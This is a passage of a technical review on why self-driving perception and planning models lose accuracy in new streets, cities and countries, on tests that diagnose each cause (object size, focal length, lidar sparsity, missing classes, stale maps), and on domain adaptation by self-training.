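Both *Polymap* and *MapLightning* treat overlap between training and test streets as a minor problem for object detection, because the cars on a street change from one visit to the next. A result from Poh and colleagues suggests that it may still matter. They trained SparseDrive, a model that detects objects, draws the map and plans a path, once on the original nuScenes split and once on a split that keeps training and test streets separate. With separate streets, its mapping score fell by about three-fifths, from 55.1 to 22.3, and its detection score fell by about a fifth, from 41.8 to 32.8. The two versions were tested on different scenes, so harder streets could explain part of the loss.

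To remove this uncertainty, Poh and colleagues ran a stricter comparison on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths on recorded drives. The comparison tests planning, but it measures the same dependence on familiar places. In the original split, 89.6 per cent of test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They made a new split with training and test scenes on separate streets, trained one version of each model on each split, and compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. For many of these scenes, only the version trained on the original split had trained on other drives past the same spot.

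The three models with sensors lost between 3.4 and 6.1 points out of 100. A model that received only the car's own speed and past path lost 1.5 points. It can't recognise streets, so its loss gives a rough idea of how much of the others' loss comes from the change in training data. DiffusionDrive lost the most, and its loss was 6.9 points where an old training drive had passed within 5 metres and 0.7 points elsewhere.

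Testing each version on its own test set would have hidden much of this loss. One camera-only model seemed to lose only 0.3 points that way, but it lost 3.8 when both versions were tested on the same scenes. The sensor-free model gained 2.3 points on the new test set, so the two sets were not equally difficult. A fair test needs separate streets for training and testing, but a team that compares two splits also has to use the same test scenes for both.

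Researchers disagree about how much memorised places help planners. Poh and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Löwens, Funke and Condurache, who removed Pittsburgh from the training data and found no loss for a planner called DrivoR on a benchmark that includes artificially re-rendered views. Poh and colleagues also removed Pittsburgh, but tested two other planners on recorded scenes. Both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in other cities. The sensor-free model also lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh, so street recognition cannot explain the whole loss. It is still unclear whether street recognition affects scores on re-rendered views.

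### CityTransfer-Bench

Different streets in one city still share signs, vehicles and the side of the road that traffic drives on. *CityGen* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) introduces CityTransfer-Bench, a benchmark built from nuScenes that tests models in a different country from the one they trained in. Models train on three districts of Singapore, where traffic drives on the left, and are tested in Boston, where it drives on the right. The paper also presents an image generator meant to reduce the loss of accuracy.

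The benchmark covers three tasks, each with an existing model. StreamPETR detects objects from several cameras, Cross-View Transformer segments the scene in a bird's-eye view, and UniAD predicts traffic and plans a path. Qian and colleagues compare training on Singapore alone with training on both cities:

| Task and score on Boston | Trained on both cities | Trained on Singapore | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
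| Detection, mean AP | 16.45 | 10.18 | −38% |
| Segmentation, mean IoU at the 0.40 threshold | 76.01 | 43.47 | −43% |
| Planning, mean distance from the human path | 0.871 m | 1.045 m | +20% |
| Planning, collision rate | 0.373% | 0.442% | +18% |

The losses in perception are large, but they do not cleanly measure the effect of moving from Singapore to Boston. The two-city model trained on 28,130 samples and the Singapore model on 12,435, so some of the two-city model's advantage may come from having more data. Qian and colleagues also do not say whether they kept the Boston test scenes out of the two-city training. If they did not, the two-city model's scores are too high and the measured gap is too large. Its detection score is also low, at 16.45, compared with the 41.8 that SparseDrive reached on the ordinary nuScenes test. A stronger detector might lose more or less than 38 per cent.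 Training a third model on 12,435 samples from Boston alone and testing it on other Boston streets would settle most of these doubts.

### Prediction and planning between cities

Some of the accuracy lost in a new city comes from prediction rather than perception. The prediction models in *UniTraj* receive labelled vehicle tracks and a finished map, so they cannot misread an image. Feng and colleagues trained one of them on 10,000 samples from a single city and tested it in others. They report an error that is mainly the distance in metres between the true end point and the nearest of six predicted end points, plus a penalty if the model gave that path a low probability.

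In Singapore, the locally trained model had an error of 2.1, compared with 3.5 for the model trained in Pittsburgh and 3.4 for the one trained in Boston. The models were trained on equal numbers of samples, so the gap wasn't caused by one city supplying more data. The loss of accuracy also depended on direction. The Pittsburgh model's error in Boston was only 0.5 higher than the local model's, while the Boston model's error in Pittsburgh was 1.7 higher. Testing a model from one city in another is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy would be lost in the opposite direction.

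In *RoCA*, Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2025) tested planners trained in Boston on Singapore, and the reverse, both without adaptation and after fine-tuning on data from the new city. A planner called VAD, trained in Boston, had a collision rate of 0.430 per cent in Singapore, which fine-tuning reduced to 0.263 per cent. When VAD was trained in Singapore and tested in Boston, fine-tuning reduced the rate from 0.224 to 0.190 per cent. Fine-tuning brought VAD's planned paths only about 4 per cent closer to those of human drivers, but it brought the paths of another planner, SparseDrive, 34 to 40 per cent closer. These results show what local data adds to a planner already trained in another city, and a planner trained only in the new city could score differently.

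### Misleading scores

**Different label rules** can lower a detector's measured accuracy even when it detects objects correctly. KITTI's annotators labelled only the cars in front of the vehicle, while nuScenes and Waymo annotators labelled cars all around it. If a team ran a detector trained on nuScenes on a full KITTI scan, every car it correctly found behind the vehicle would count as a false alarm. Before comparing accuracy on the two datasets, the team has to restrict both to the same area, object classes and minimum object size.

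**Different sensors** can have a similar effect. In *Revisiting Cross-Domain Problem for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2024) had to shift the lidar data from KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo to a common ground level, because each dataset places its origin differently and a detector could otherwise put every box at the wrong height. They could not remove the difference in the number of laser beams. They also found that adding camera images made some results between datasets worse, and attributed this to inconsistent data and calibration. A team that drives its own car in the new place avoids most of these problems, but its result applies only to that set of sensors.

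**An easier test dataset** can make a loss of accuracy look like a gain. In the same experiments, a detector trained on nuScenes, which was recorded in Boston and Singapore, scored 51.7 AP on nuScenes and 63.0 on KITTI, which was recorded in Germany (both measured from above). Its score rose by 11 points, but a detector trained on KITTI scored 81.7 there, so the accuracy lost by training elsewhere was 18.7 points. KITTI's lidar has twice as many beams as nuScenes's, which makes cars easier for both detectors to find.

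The size of the gap also depends on the score used. When Zhang and colleagues required the correct height as well, the detector trained on nuScenes scored 25.3 on KITTI and the one trained on KITTI scored 70.5, a gap of 45.2 points. An adaptation that gained 10 points would close about half the gap in the bird's-eye-view score, but less than a quarter of the gap in the 3D score.

An average can hide the failure of one class. In two of the district tests by Lilja and colleagues, a mapping model had nearly the same mean score, 15.0 and 14.9, but its score for pedestrian crossings was 11.1 in the first and 5.9 in the second. Better scores for lane dividers and road edges made up the difference. The problem gets worse with more classes. If a segmentation model's IoU for one of 19 classes falls from 60 to 0, the mean drops by only about 3 points.

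**Open-loop planning scores** can miss collisions. In an open-loop test, the planner proposes a path for a recorded scene, and a program measures how far it is from the path the human driver took. The car never follows the proposed path. A path that strays half a metre towards a parked lorry gets the same distance error as one that strays half a metre towards an empty lane. When Poh and colleagues moved SparseDrive to separate streets, its distance error rose by 25 per cent, but its collision rate rose almost tenfold, from 0.08 to 0.79 per cent. In CityTransfer-Bench, Qian and colleagues found that extra training on images from a generator called Panacea brought the planned paths 6 per cent closer to the human ones but raised the collision rate by 26 per cent.

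Even these collision rates are open-loop figures, calculated by laying a planned path over recorded traffic. In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the car along its chosen path and the planner has to continue from wherever the car ends up, so small errors can add up. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, 2026) tested a driving policy from Boston this way in Singapore scenarios. It reached its goal in only 42 per cent of them, but in over 90 per cent after practice in a simulator built from the Singapore map, so most of the scenarios were drivable. The policy received the positions of nearby vehicles and the road layout directly from the simulator, so these figures don't include camera or lidar errors. A perception team can include them by feeding its own detections to the planner in the same kind of test.

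## Finding the cause of the loss

A detector that loses 70 points of AP in a new country may be missing most of the cars, or it may be finding nearly all of them and drawing the boxes slightly wrong. Adjusting for the local average car size can correct many of the boxes, but detecting missed objects usually requires new data or a better sensor. To find the cause, engineers change one thing at a time, either in the recordings or in the detector's output, and score the same scenes again. If the score recovers, what they changed was at least part of the cause.

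### Object size

Wang and colleagues used this method to show that car size explained much of the loss between countries. They converted KITTI, nuScenes and three datasets from American cities (Argoverse, Lyft and Waymo) to one format, then trained PointRCNN on each and tested it on all five. The table gives the 3D AP, at an IoU threshold of 0.7, for unobstructed cars within 30 metres.

| Trained on → tested on | No change | True sizes swapped in | Mean-size correction | 10 labelled local scenes | Trained locally |
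|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI → Waymo | 11.9 | 77.1 | 53.3 | 70.9 | 85.3 |
| KITTI → Lyft | 51.8 | 74.8 | 73.3 | 78.1 | 87.3 |
| KITTI → Argoverse | 27.7 | 65.7 | 48.2 | 49.2 | 57.8 |
| KITTI → nuScenes | 13.3 | 33.5 | 23.9 | 21.7 | 38.1 |
| Waymo → KITTI | 13.1 | 78.2 | 48.7 | 67.0 | 82.5 |

"Train in Germany, Test in the USA" first checked whether the detectors were missing cars. On KITTI, it lowered the overlap with the true box (intersection over union, or IoU) that a predicted box needs to count as correct, and the scores rose. At thresholds below about 0.4, detectors trained on the other four datasets did roughly as well as the one trained on KITTI, so they were finding the cars but drawing the boxes inaccurately.

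Next they gave every roughly correct box the true length, width and height of its car, without changing the box's position or heading. This raised the KITTI detector's score on Waymo from 11.9 to 77.1. The Waymo detector's score also rose slightly, to 86.2, so the gap between the two shrank from 73 points to 9.

The average car sizes show why the loss was so large. The supplement by Wang and colleagues puts the mean labelled car at 3.89 × 1.62 × 1.53 metres in KITTI and 4.80 × 2.11 × 1.79 metres in Waymo. Suppose a detector finds an average Waymo car, centres its box perfectly, but gives it the average KITTI size. The smaller box lies wholly inside the larger one, so the IoU is the ratio of their sizes:

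- From above: (3.89 × 1.62) / (4.80 × 2.11) = 6.30 / 10.13 = 0.62
- In 3D: (3.89 × 1.62 × 1.53) / (4.80 × 2.11 × 1.79) = 9.64 / 18.13 = 0.53

Both values are below 0.7, so the benchmark counts this car as missed and the box as a false alarm.

A team can't look up the true size of each car on the road, but it can find out the average. The correction that Wang and colleagues propose, statistical normalisation, needs no labelled scenes from the new place:

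1. Subtract the source's mean height, width and length from the target's. From KITTI to Waymo, the differences are +0.26, +0.49 and +0.91 metres.
2. Add them to every labelled car box in the source data, and stretch the lidar points inside to fit.
3. Fine-tune the detector on the altered scenes.

For a detector trained on KITTI and tested on Waymo, this method closed 56 per cent of the accuracy gap in 3D and 88 per cent of the gap in the view from above. Adding the same size differences directly to the detector's output worked much worse. For a detector trained on Waymo and tested on KITTI, it lowered the 3D score from 13.1 to 3.9. The detector had already adjusted its boxes partway towards the local sizes, so adding the full difference overshot.

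The averages can also come from car sales, and correcting with them worked almost as well as using the labels. American cars sold over four years were on average 0.75 metres longer than German ones. The two groups differed in width by only 0.14 metres, while the labelled cars in Waymo and KITTI differ in width by 0.49 metres. Wang and colleagues suggest that the choice of cities and KITTI's age explain such mismatches. Labelling may also contribute, because Waymo's "car" class includes all kinds of vehicles. Some of the apparent difference between countries may therefore come from the datasets. Among the American datasets, the correction helped less and sometimes made results worse.

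### What later work changed

Newer detectors have the same problem. In their 2024 re-examination, Zhang and colleagues found that PV-RCNN scored 91.2 on KITTI's easy cases when trained on KITTI but 25.1 when trained on Waymo. A transformer-based detector's score fell from 82.6 to 35.3.

They also scored each dimension separately, requiring an overlap of 0.85. PV-RCNN, trained on Waymo and tested on KITTI, scored 89.0 for height, 73.9 for length and only 12.1 for width. This is surprising, because a lidar behind a car gets many points from the car's rear, which shows its width, and few from its far end. The missing view of the far side can't be the whole explanation, because the detector also got the width wrong when it had the points to measure it.

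Malić, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2025), in *GBlobs*, offer a possible reason. Detectors usually receive each lidar point as coordinates measured from the sensor, so they can learn where objects tend to be as well as what shape they have. GBlobs removes the absolute position. It groups the points into small cells and describes each cell by how its *N* points *p*ᵢ spread around their mean *μ*:

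*Σ* = (1/*N*) ∑ (*p*ᵢ − *μ*)(*p*ᵢ − *μ*)ᵀ

If the points on a car door keep the same arrangement, their spread *Σ* is the same wherever the car stands. With this input, the Voxel R-CNN detector improved from 19.3 to 78.8 AP on cars when trained on Waymo and tested on KITTI, without any information about German car sizes. The detector still receives position through the arrangement of the cells, but depends on it less. When Malić and colleagues combined *Σ* with absolute coordinates for a detector trained on nuScenes and tested on KITTI, most of the gain disappeared.

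Size errors cause the drop in score that Wang and colleagues measured, but a detector may make those errors because it relies on position instead of visible shape. Two different repairs each recovered most of a similar loss, so a team can't add their gains together as if each repair fixed a separate cause.

*CornerPoint3D* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a car needs to know where the near surfaces of other vehicles are more than it needs the whole box, since those surfaces are what it could hit. Its score is 1 / (1 + *G*), where *G* is the sum of three errors in metres: the distance between the predicted and true corners nearest the car, and the distance of each of the two neighbouring predicted corners from the true near edges.

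If the KITTI-sized box from the earlier example is centred on the average Waymo car, its near end is 46 centimetres too far away, *G* is 1.22 and the score is 0.45. If the box's nearest corner is in the right place instead, *G* is 0 and the score is 1. The bird's-eye-view IoU is 0.62 in both cases, although only the centred box could make the self-driving car brake too late.

### Camera focal length and position

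Camera-based detectors have a further problem, because they have to judge distance partly from how large things look. An object of size *S* at distance *x* covers

*s* = *f* × *S* / (*x* − *t*)

pixels, where *f* is the focal length in pixels and *t* is how far forward the camera sits from the point where distances start. Waymo's front camera has a focal length of about 2,070 pixels and KITTI's about 707. A car 1.5 metres high and 30 metres from the camera is therefore 104 pixels high in a Waymo image but only 35 in a KITTI image. In a Waymo image, a car 35 pixels high would be 88 metres away, so a detector trained on Waymo could put the KITTI car almost three times too far away.

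Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Dataset Sensor Alignment*, tested the effect of focal length by digitally zooming the images. They trained the DETR3D detector on Waymo, where it scored 57.7, averaged over vehicles, pedestrians and bicycles. When they shrank Waymo's own test images to a focal length of 1,780, the score fell to 12.5, although the streets and cars were the same. Enlarging the Argoverse 2 images raised the score there from 7.3 to 37.8.

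Another check compares KITTI and KITTI-360, two datasets from the same city with the same streets and types of car but different focal lengths. A detector trained on KITTI-360 scored only 3.2 on KITTI. After Zheng and colleagues resized the images to a common focal length, it scored 34.6, slightly more than a detector trained on KITTI itself. If the datasets had come from different countries, the same failure would have looked like an effect of geography.

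Adding more data didn't solve the problem. Zheng and colleagues' results for DETR3D are mixed, although they call the losses from simply pooling datasets drastic. The model's nuScenes score rose from 36.3 to 46.2 as they added five other datasets, but its KITTI score fell from 41.4 to 36.3 when they added KITTI-360. Its score on Waymo, which was not yet in the training data, fell from 5.2 to 3.3 as the pool grew from two datasets to five. The training examples were inconsistent because the same apparent size corresponded to different distances in different datasets.

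They then aligned the datasets in three ways:

- They resized all images to Waymo's focal length.
- They made the image region that the detector samples depend on the camera's forward position. When they moved the camera randomly by up to 2 metres forward or back, this kept the score at 35.4, compared with 27.9 without it.
- They moved the origin of each dataset's coordinates to a matching place. Aligning the ground level alone brought no significant gain, so they tried a grid of heights and forward positions and kept the best, which requires some labelled data from each dataset.

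With all three changes, the detector trained on the five other datasets scored 45.2 on Waymo instead of 3.3. A detector trained on nuScenes alone averaged 0.7 on the other datasets without any of the changes, 23.0 with resizing and 30.2 with all three. A second detector, BEVDet, gained little from correcting for focal length alone, because it still placed objects at the wrong height. How much each mismatch matters therefore depends on the detector as well as the cameras.

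Alignment also leaves some loss that has other causes. The nuScenes detector scored 33.0 on Waymo after all three changes, while the detector trained on Waymo scored 57.6.

### Lidar beams and mounting height

Lidar measures distance directly, but detectors still depend on the pattern of points. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which dataset a car's points came from, and it was right at least 97 per cent of the time. But correcting for car size recovered far more accuracy than would be expected if the point pattern were the main cause of the loss, so even an obvious difference between datasets can have little effect on accuracy.

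The number of points matters more when the new sensor is much sparser. Among cars in the front camera's view and within 70 metres, the average car has 1,356 lidar points in Waymo and 86 in nuScenes. Malić and colleagues list 64 beams over a vertical angle of 26.8 degrees for KITTI's lidar, and 32 beams over 40 degrees for the nuScenes lidar. Beams spread out with distance, so if they were evenly spaced, neighbouring beams would be 37 centimetres apart at 50 metres for KITTI and 1.13 metres apart for nuScenes. At that distance, a car 1.5 metres high would get about four rows of points from the KITTI lidar and one or two from the nuScenes lidar.

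Sparse data typically causes a loss of accuracy that grows steeply with distance. Even when Wang and colleagues trained and tested PointRCNN on nuScenes, its bird's-eye-view score fell from 73.2 within 30 metres to 17.1 between 30 and 50 metres. On Waymo, it fell only from 90.4 to 87.5.

Moving from Waymo to nuScenes also separates the effect of sparse points from that of car size, because the two datasets' average cars differ by less than 8 per cent in every dimension. When Zhang and colleagues trained PV-RCNN on Waymo, it still scored only 24.5 on nuScenes, compared with 41.3 when they trained it on nuScenes. GBlobs raised Voxel R-CNN's car score in the same transfer only from 19.1 to 20.1. In nuScenes, 94 per cent of the occupied cells contain only one or two points, too few to describe a shape.

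To test whether sparser lidar data causes the loss, a team can remove points from its home recordings until they are as sparse as the new lidar's, then run the detector again. Malić and colleagues removed points from KITTI scans at random. With about a quarter of its points left, a KITTI scan had roughly as many as a nuScenes scan. Removing whole beams would be more realistic, because it leaves the same horizontal gaps as a cheaper sensor.

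The lidar's mounting height affects both the coordinates and the view. If a dataset measures height from the lidar, a higher mount gives the ground a lower coordinate, and Zhang and colleagues had to remove this difference before comparing datasets. In KITTI, the origin is 1.73 metres above the road, so the centre of a car 1.5 metres high is at −0.98 metres. In Waymo, the origin is at road level, so the same car's centre is at +0.75 metres. Shifting the coordinates can't undo the change in view, because a lidar on a truck looks over cars that would block one on a saloon. A team can shift the coordinates first and then check what loss remains. A detector that scores well when boxes are compared from above but badly in 3D probably misjudges how high objects sit or how tall they are.

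### Distance cues and Volvo's kangaroos

A camera can also judge distance from where an object touches the ground. On a flat road, the farther away something stands, the closer its feet are to the horizon in the image. If the camera is *h* metres above the road and the feet are *v* pixels below the horizon, the distance is

*d* = *f* × *h* / *v*.

In 2017, Volvo found that its Large Animal Detection system misjudged the distance to hopping kangaroos in Australia (Matthews, 2017). The system, which watched for deer, elk and caribou in the S90 and XC90 models, used the ground as its reference point for distance. David Pickett, Volvo Australia's technical manager, told the broadcaster ABC that a kangaroo in mid-air "actually looks like it's further away" and then looks closer when it lands.

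The press reports give no measured errors, but an example with invented figures shows how large the error from the formula can be. Suppose a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels is 1.4 metres above the road, and a kangaroo is 20 metres ahead. When the kangaroo is on the ground, its feet are 70 pixels below the horizon and the formula gives the right distance. When its feet are half a metre off the ground, they are only 45 pixels below the horizon, and the formula gives 31 metres. With every hop, the kangaroo would appear to move 11 metres farther away and then return.

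The Drive's *Volvo's Self-Driving Cars Can't Understand Kangaroos* explains that tests in Sweden had not revealed the weakness because moose stay fairly level as they move. More tests with moose would not have revealed it either. Pickett also said that a kangaroo's shape changes between sitting, standing and hopping, which makes it harder to recognise as well as to locate. Just Auto's *Saving Skippy* reports that Volvo had been testing self-driving XC90s in a nature reserve near Canberra since late 2015 and expected to find a technical solution.

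A team can separate recognition errors from distance errors by comparing the camera's distance estimate with a lidar measurement in every frame. If the detector recognises the animal throughout but the distance error rises and falls with each hop, the error comes from using the ground to judge distance. Steep roads can cause similar errors in a system that assumes flat ground, even when there are no unusual animals.

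### Objects outside the class list

Many models choose a class with the softmax function, which turns a raw score *z* for each class into a probability:

*p*ᵢ = e^(*z*ᵢ) / ∑ e^(*z*ⱼ)

The probabilities always add up to 1, so an object that belongs to none of the classes still has to share them out. Suppose a model has only three classes and meets an auto-rickshaw and a hand cart. With these invented scores, it would produce the following:

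| Object | Raw scores: car, cyclist, background | Car | Cyclist | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-rickshaw | 3, 1, 0 | 84% | 11% | 4% |
| Hand cart | 0, 1, 4 | 2% | 5% | 94% |

The model labels the auto-rickshaw a car with 84 per cent confidence. Scores of −7, −9 and −10 would give the same result, because softmax uses only the differences between scores. The auto-rickshaw can match every class badly and still get a confident label, as long as it matches one class less badly than the others.

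The detector may treat a hand cart as background and draw no box around it. Training can encourage this if hand carts appear in the training images but annotators had no class for them, because the detector then learns to treat them like walls and bushes. Some detectors score each class separately, so all the scores for an object can be low at once. If they all fall below the confidence threshold, the detector also draws no box.

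Datasets also define their classes differently. Argoverse labels Ford F-Series pickups as cars, while nuScenes labels some of them as trucks. Waymo's "car" class is broader than KITTI's, so a detector trained on Waymo tends to draw car boxes around trucks, and those boxes count as false alarms when it is tested on KITTI.

To check for a class-list problem, a team can merge the fine classes into broad ones, such as "vehicle", and score the output again. If accuracy recovers, the model found the objects but assigned them the wrong fine classes. *An Empirical Study on Knowledge Transfer under Domain and Label Shifts* (2026) reports this pattern in lidar models moved between datasets without retraining, which did well on broad classes but much worse on finer ones.

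The study also froze pretrained networks and trained only a simple final classifier on the new labels. The classifier still did worse on classes that were new or split from an old one than on classes that stayed the same. A team can run the same test with a few hundred labelled auto-rickshaws. If the new classifier separates them from cars, the network already captures the difference and mainly lacked a class for it. If it doesn't, the team probably has to retrain more of the network. Neither test works for objects that the detector never drew a box around, so someone has to look for those in the recordings.

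### Usual surroundings and maps

A model can also rely on what usually surrounds an object. The Cityscapes model that mistook muddy Indian verges for road had probably learned to identify the edge of the road by its kerb. This works well in places like those in the training data, because a kerb is easier to detect than a slight change in the surface.

Engineers can test whether a model depends on context by changing an object's surroundings but not its own pixels, then checking whether the label changes. They could add a kerb to an image of a muddy verge, or paste a correctly recognised cow from a field onto a motorway. Pasting can leave visible edges, so they should also paste the cow into a similar field as a control.

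Researchers can rotate a whole lidar scan around the sensor, which changes the direction of every object but not its distance or number of points. If the detector then misses cars it had found before, it has learned where cars usually are. Malić and colleagues cite earlier findings that detectors using absolute coordinates are very sensitive to such changes in direction.

A stack may also use an HD map to decide where to look for traffic lights, which lane a vehicle is in, or whether an object is on the road. Without a map, it has to work this out from live data, and errors increase most where road markings are worn or hidden. A model that draws the map while driving may not be an adequate substitute. Lilja and colleagues found that such models had partly memorised the streets they were trained on.

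A stale map can be worse than none, because it supplies a precise wrong answer. Suppose a stack combines the map's position for a lane edge, *m*, with the camera's, *c*, and weights each by its expected error *σ*:

position = (*m*/*σ*ₘ² + *c*/*σ*_c²) / (1/*σ*ₘ² + 1/*σ*_c²)

If roadworks have moved a lane edge by 1 metre, the old map still places it at 0 metres, while the camera correctly places it at 1 metre. Weighting each source by the inverse square of its expected error, 0.1 metres for the map and 0.3 metres for the camera, gives a combined position of 0.10 metres, only a tenth of the true shift. In rain, with an expected camera error of 0.6 metres, the stack would move the edge by less than 3 centimetres. This weighting is sound as long as the map is current, but the map's expected error doesn't include the possibility that someone has repainted the road. A stack therefore needs a separate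 check for large disagreements between the map and the sensors.

A team can measure how much perception depends on the map by running the same recording three times, once with the current map, once with no map, and once with a map in which the team has moved a lane. If the output follows the moved lane even though the cameras clearly show the real one, the system relies too heavily on the map.

### Matching symptoms to tests

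Several causes can produce the same symptom, so the tests in the last column are needed to tell them apart. Coordinates and focal length are worth checking first, because the checks are quick and an error in either can distort every later result.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| Score is good from above but poor in 3D | Wrong ground level or object height | Align the ground level, then swap in true heights |
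| Camera distances are wrong by a similar factor at every range | Different focal length | Resize the images to the training focal length |
| Score recovers at a lower IoU threshold, and boxes match the size of cars in the training data | Object size | Swap in true sizes and leave positions unchanged |
| Lidar detection gets much worse with distance | Too few points | Remove beams from home recordings to match the new sensor |
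| An object's distance jumps as it hops, or is wrong on slopes | Reliance on ground contact | Compare camera and lidar distances frame by frame |
| One type of local object always gets the same wrong label, or no box | Missing class | Score with broader classes, then train a new final classifier on local labels |
| Familiar objects fail in unusual places | Reliance on context or position | Keep the object and change its surroundings, or rotate the lidar scan |
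| Errors recur at one location or begin after roadworks | Missing or stale map | Rerun the recording without the map and with an altered one |

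## Adapting to a new place without local labels

A car can record traffic in Bangalore much faster than people can label it. Annotators needed 3.3 hours per image for the ACDC dataset. Domain adaptation uses the unlabelled recordings to adjust a model trained elsewhere. It can correct the size of the boxes a detector draws around cars, but it can't add a class for auto-rickshaws if the model lacks one.

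### The Ben-David bound

In work published in 2007 and 2010, Shai Ben-David and colleagues derived an upper limit on a model's error in a new place. For every model *h* in a set of candidate models,

*ε*_target(*h*) ≤ *ε*_source(*h*) + *d* + *λ*.

The left side is the share of wrong answers that *h* gives in the new place. The right side adds up the following:

- *ε*_source(*h*) is the model's error at home, which ordinary training keeps small.
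- *d* is the divergence between the two places. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) defines it as the largest value of |Pr_source(*h*₁ ≠ *h*₂) − Pr_target(*h*₁ ≠ *h*₂)| over all pairs of candidate models. It is large if two models can agree on nearly everything at home and still disagree often in the new place, because home data then can't settle which of them is right. Estimating *d* takes no labels, since it only compares predictions.
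- *λ* is the error of the best joint model, meaning the smallest sum of home error and new-place error that any single candidate can reach.

If the three values are 0.04, 0.15 and 0.02, the error in the new place is at most 0.21. It could be far lower, so the bound is better at showing what can go wrong than at predicting a score. (*Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023), a paper on language processing, writes ½*d*, which gives the same limit under a definition of *d* that is twice as large.)

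Some adaptation methods try to reduce *d* directly. Engineers train a second network, the discriminator, to tell from the model's internal features whether an image came from home or the new place, and they train the model to make the discriminator fail. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) traces this idea to the bound but adds that the reasoning is not entirely precise.

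Matching the features can increase errors if the mix of classes differs. Suppose cyclists are 10 per cent of road users at home and 50 per cent in the new city. If the features have the same distribution in both places, the model will label the same share of road users as cyclists in both. A model that is right at home will therefore label only 10 per cent of road users in the new city as cyclists, and mislabel at least 40 per cent of road users there. *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations* (2020) notes a related trade-off, in which a narrower set of candidate models tightens the estimate of *d* but raises *λ*, which nobody can observe without labels.

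A large *λ* means that no single model suits both places. For example, a flat strip of ground beside the lane may be road in one country and verge in the other, but look the same to the camera. If such strips fill 10 per cent of the pixels in both places, every model gets them wrong in one place or the other, and *λ* is at least 0.10. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) quotes Ben-David's conclusion that when *λ* is large, there is no hope of finding a good target model by training on source data alone. Measuring *λ* usually takes some target labels, so a team can't rely on unlabelled recordings to detect the problem.

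A class missing from the source data raises either *λ* or *d*. If the candidate models have no output for auto-rickshaws, they all mislabel every auto-rickshaw, so *λ* is at least the share of auto-rickshaws in the new place. If engineers add an output for the class, two models can agree on every image from Phoenix and disagree on every auto-rickshaw in Bangalore. This makes *d* large, and engineers can't tell from the Phoenix labels which model is better.

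### Self-training

Most current methods let the model label the new recordings itself:

1. Train a detector on labelled home data.
2. Run it on unlabelled recordings from the new place.
3. Keep the confident predictions and treat them as labels. Researchers call these pseudo-labels.
4. Retrain the detector on the pseudo-labels.
5. Go back to step 2 with the new detector, until the results stop improving.

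Much of the gain from training a model on its own labels comes from making the examples harder after the model has labelled them. Engineers rotate the scene or stretch the cars in it, and the detector has to find the same objects again. If the examples stayed the same, the model would learn very little from its own labels.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *ST3D*, built an early version of this for lidar. They added an output that estimates how well each box overlaps the true one, measured as intersection over union (IoU), because a detector can assign high confidence to a car and still misplace its box. A box with an estimated IoU of at least 0.6 becomes a label, anything below 0.25 counts as background, and training ignores the regions in between. The system also stores labels from earlier rounds. If a box reappears in the next round, the system keeps the version with the better score.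 If it doesn't, the system keeps using the box after the first miss, excludes it from training after the second and deletes it after the third.

*ST3D*, using the SECOND-IoU detector, closed 75 per cent of the gap in 3D accuracy when moving from Waymo to KITTI and 60 per cent from nuScenes to KITTI. It closed only 34 per cent from Waymo to Lyft and 17 per cent from Waymo to nuScenes, whose lidar is much sparser. The scores are for cars only.

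Self-training accounts for a fairly small part of the Waymo-to-KITTI result. Before using any KITTI data, Yang and colleagues resized the labelled Waymo cars by random factors so that the detector would not learn one typical size. This alone raised the 3D score from 27.5 to 54.7, and self-training then raised it to 61.8. When they replaced the random resizing with a correction based on mean car size, the full procedure reached 73.4, almost the same as the 73.5 from local training.

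### How errors become labels

Self-training works less well when the first labels share a systematic error. In the same experiments, self-training without the random stretching raised the bird's-eye-view score from 67.6 to 75.5, about half of the way to the locally trained detector's 83.3. The 3D score rose only from 27.5 to 34.8, 16 per cent of the way, which a team that checked only the bird's-eye-view score could easily have missed. The pseudo-labels were good enough to improve the boxes as seen from above, but many were still wrong in 3D, and the detector learned those errors again in each round.

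The threshold matters for the same reason. In runs that started from the mean-size correction, Yang and colleagues got a 3D score of 68.0 when they accepted every box with an estimated IoU above 0.25, and 73.4 when they raised the threshold to 0.60. At 0.70 the score fell to 66.2 because too few labels remained. Finding the best threshold requires some labelled data to test on.

An average can rise while one class gets worse. Suppose the recordings contain 1,000 cars and 100 auto-rickshaws, and the detector has no class for auto-rickshaws. In the first round it confidently labels 700 cars and 60 auto-rickshaws as cars, so 92 per cent of its labels are right. After retraining it confidently labels 850 cars and 90 auto-rickshaws as cars. The number of confident labels has risen by 24 per cent, mostly because the detector finds more cars, but it now mislabels 90 per cent of the auto-rickshaws,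 up from 60 per cent. The result may be even worse for hand carts. If their scores are below the lower threshold, they count as background, and each round trains the detector to ignore them.

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for 3D LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Using Contrastive Learning* (Kaushik, Haala and Sörgel, 2025) has several networks with different designs vote on each label to reduce the errors of any single model. This helps when the networks make different mistakes. If they were all trained on the same data from the original location, and that data contains no auto-rickshaws, they can all give an auto-rickshaw the same wrong label.

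### Teachers and students

Self-training in separate rounds has the weakness that one bad set of labels shapes a whole round of training. Many newer methods therefore update the labels continuously, using two copies of the model. The student learns from the pseudo-labels, and the teacher, which produces them, is a slowly moving average of the student's weights *θ*:

*θ*_teacher ← *α* *θ*_teacher + (1 − *α*) *θ*_student

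With *α* at 0.999, a single training step moves the teacher only a thousandth of the way towards the student, so one bad batch of images has little effect on the next labels, but an error that persists for thousands of steps still affects them.

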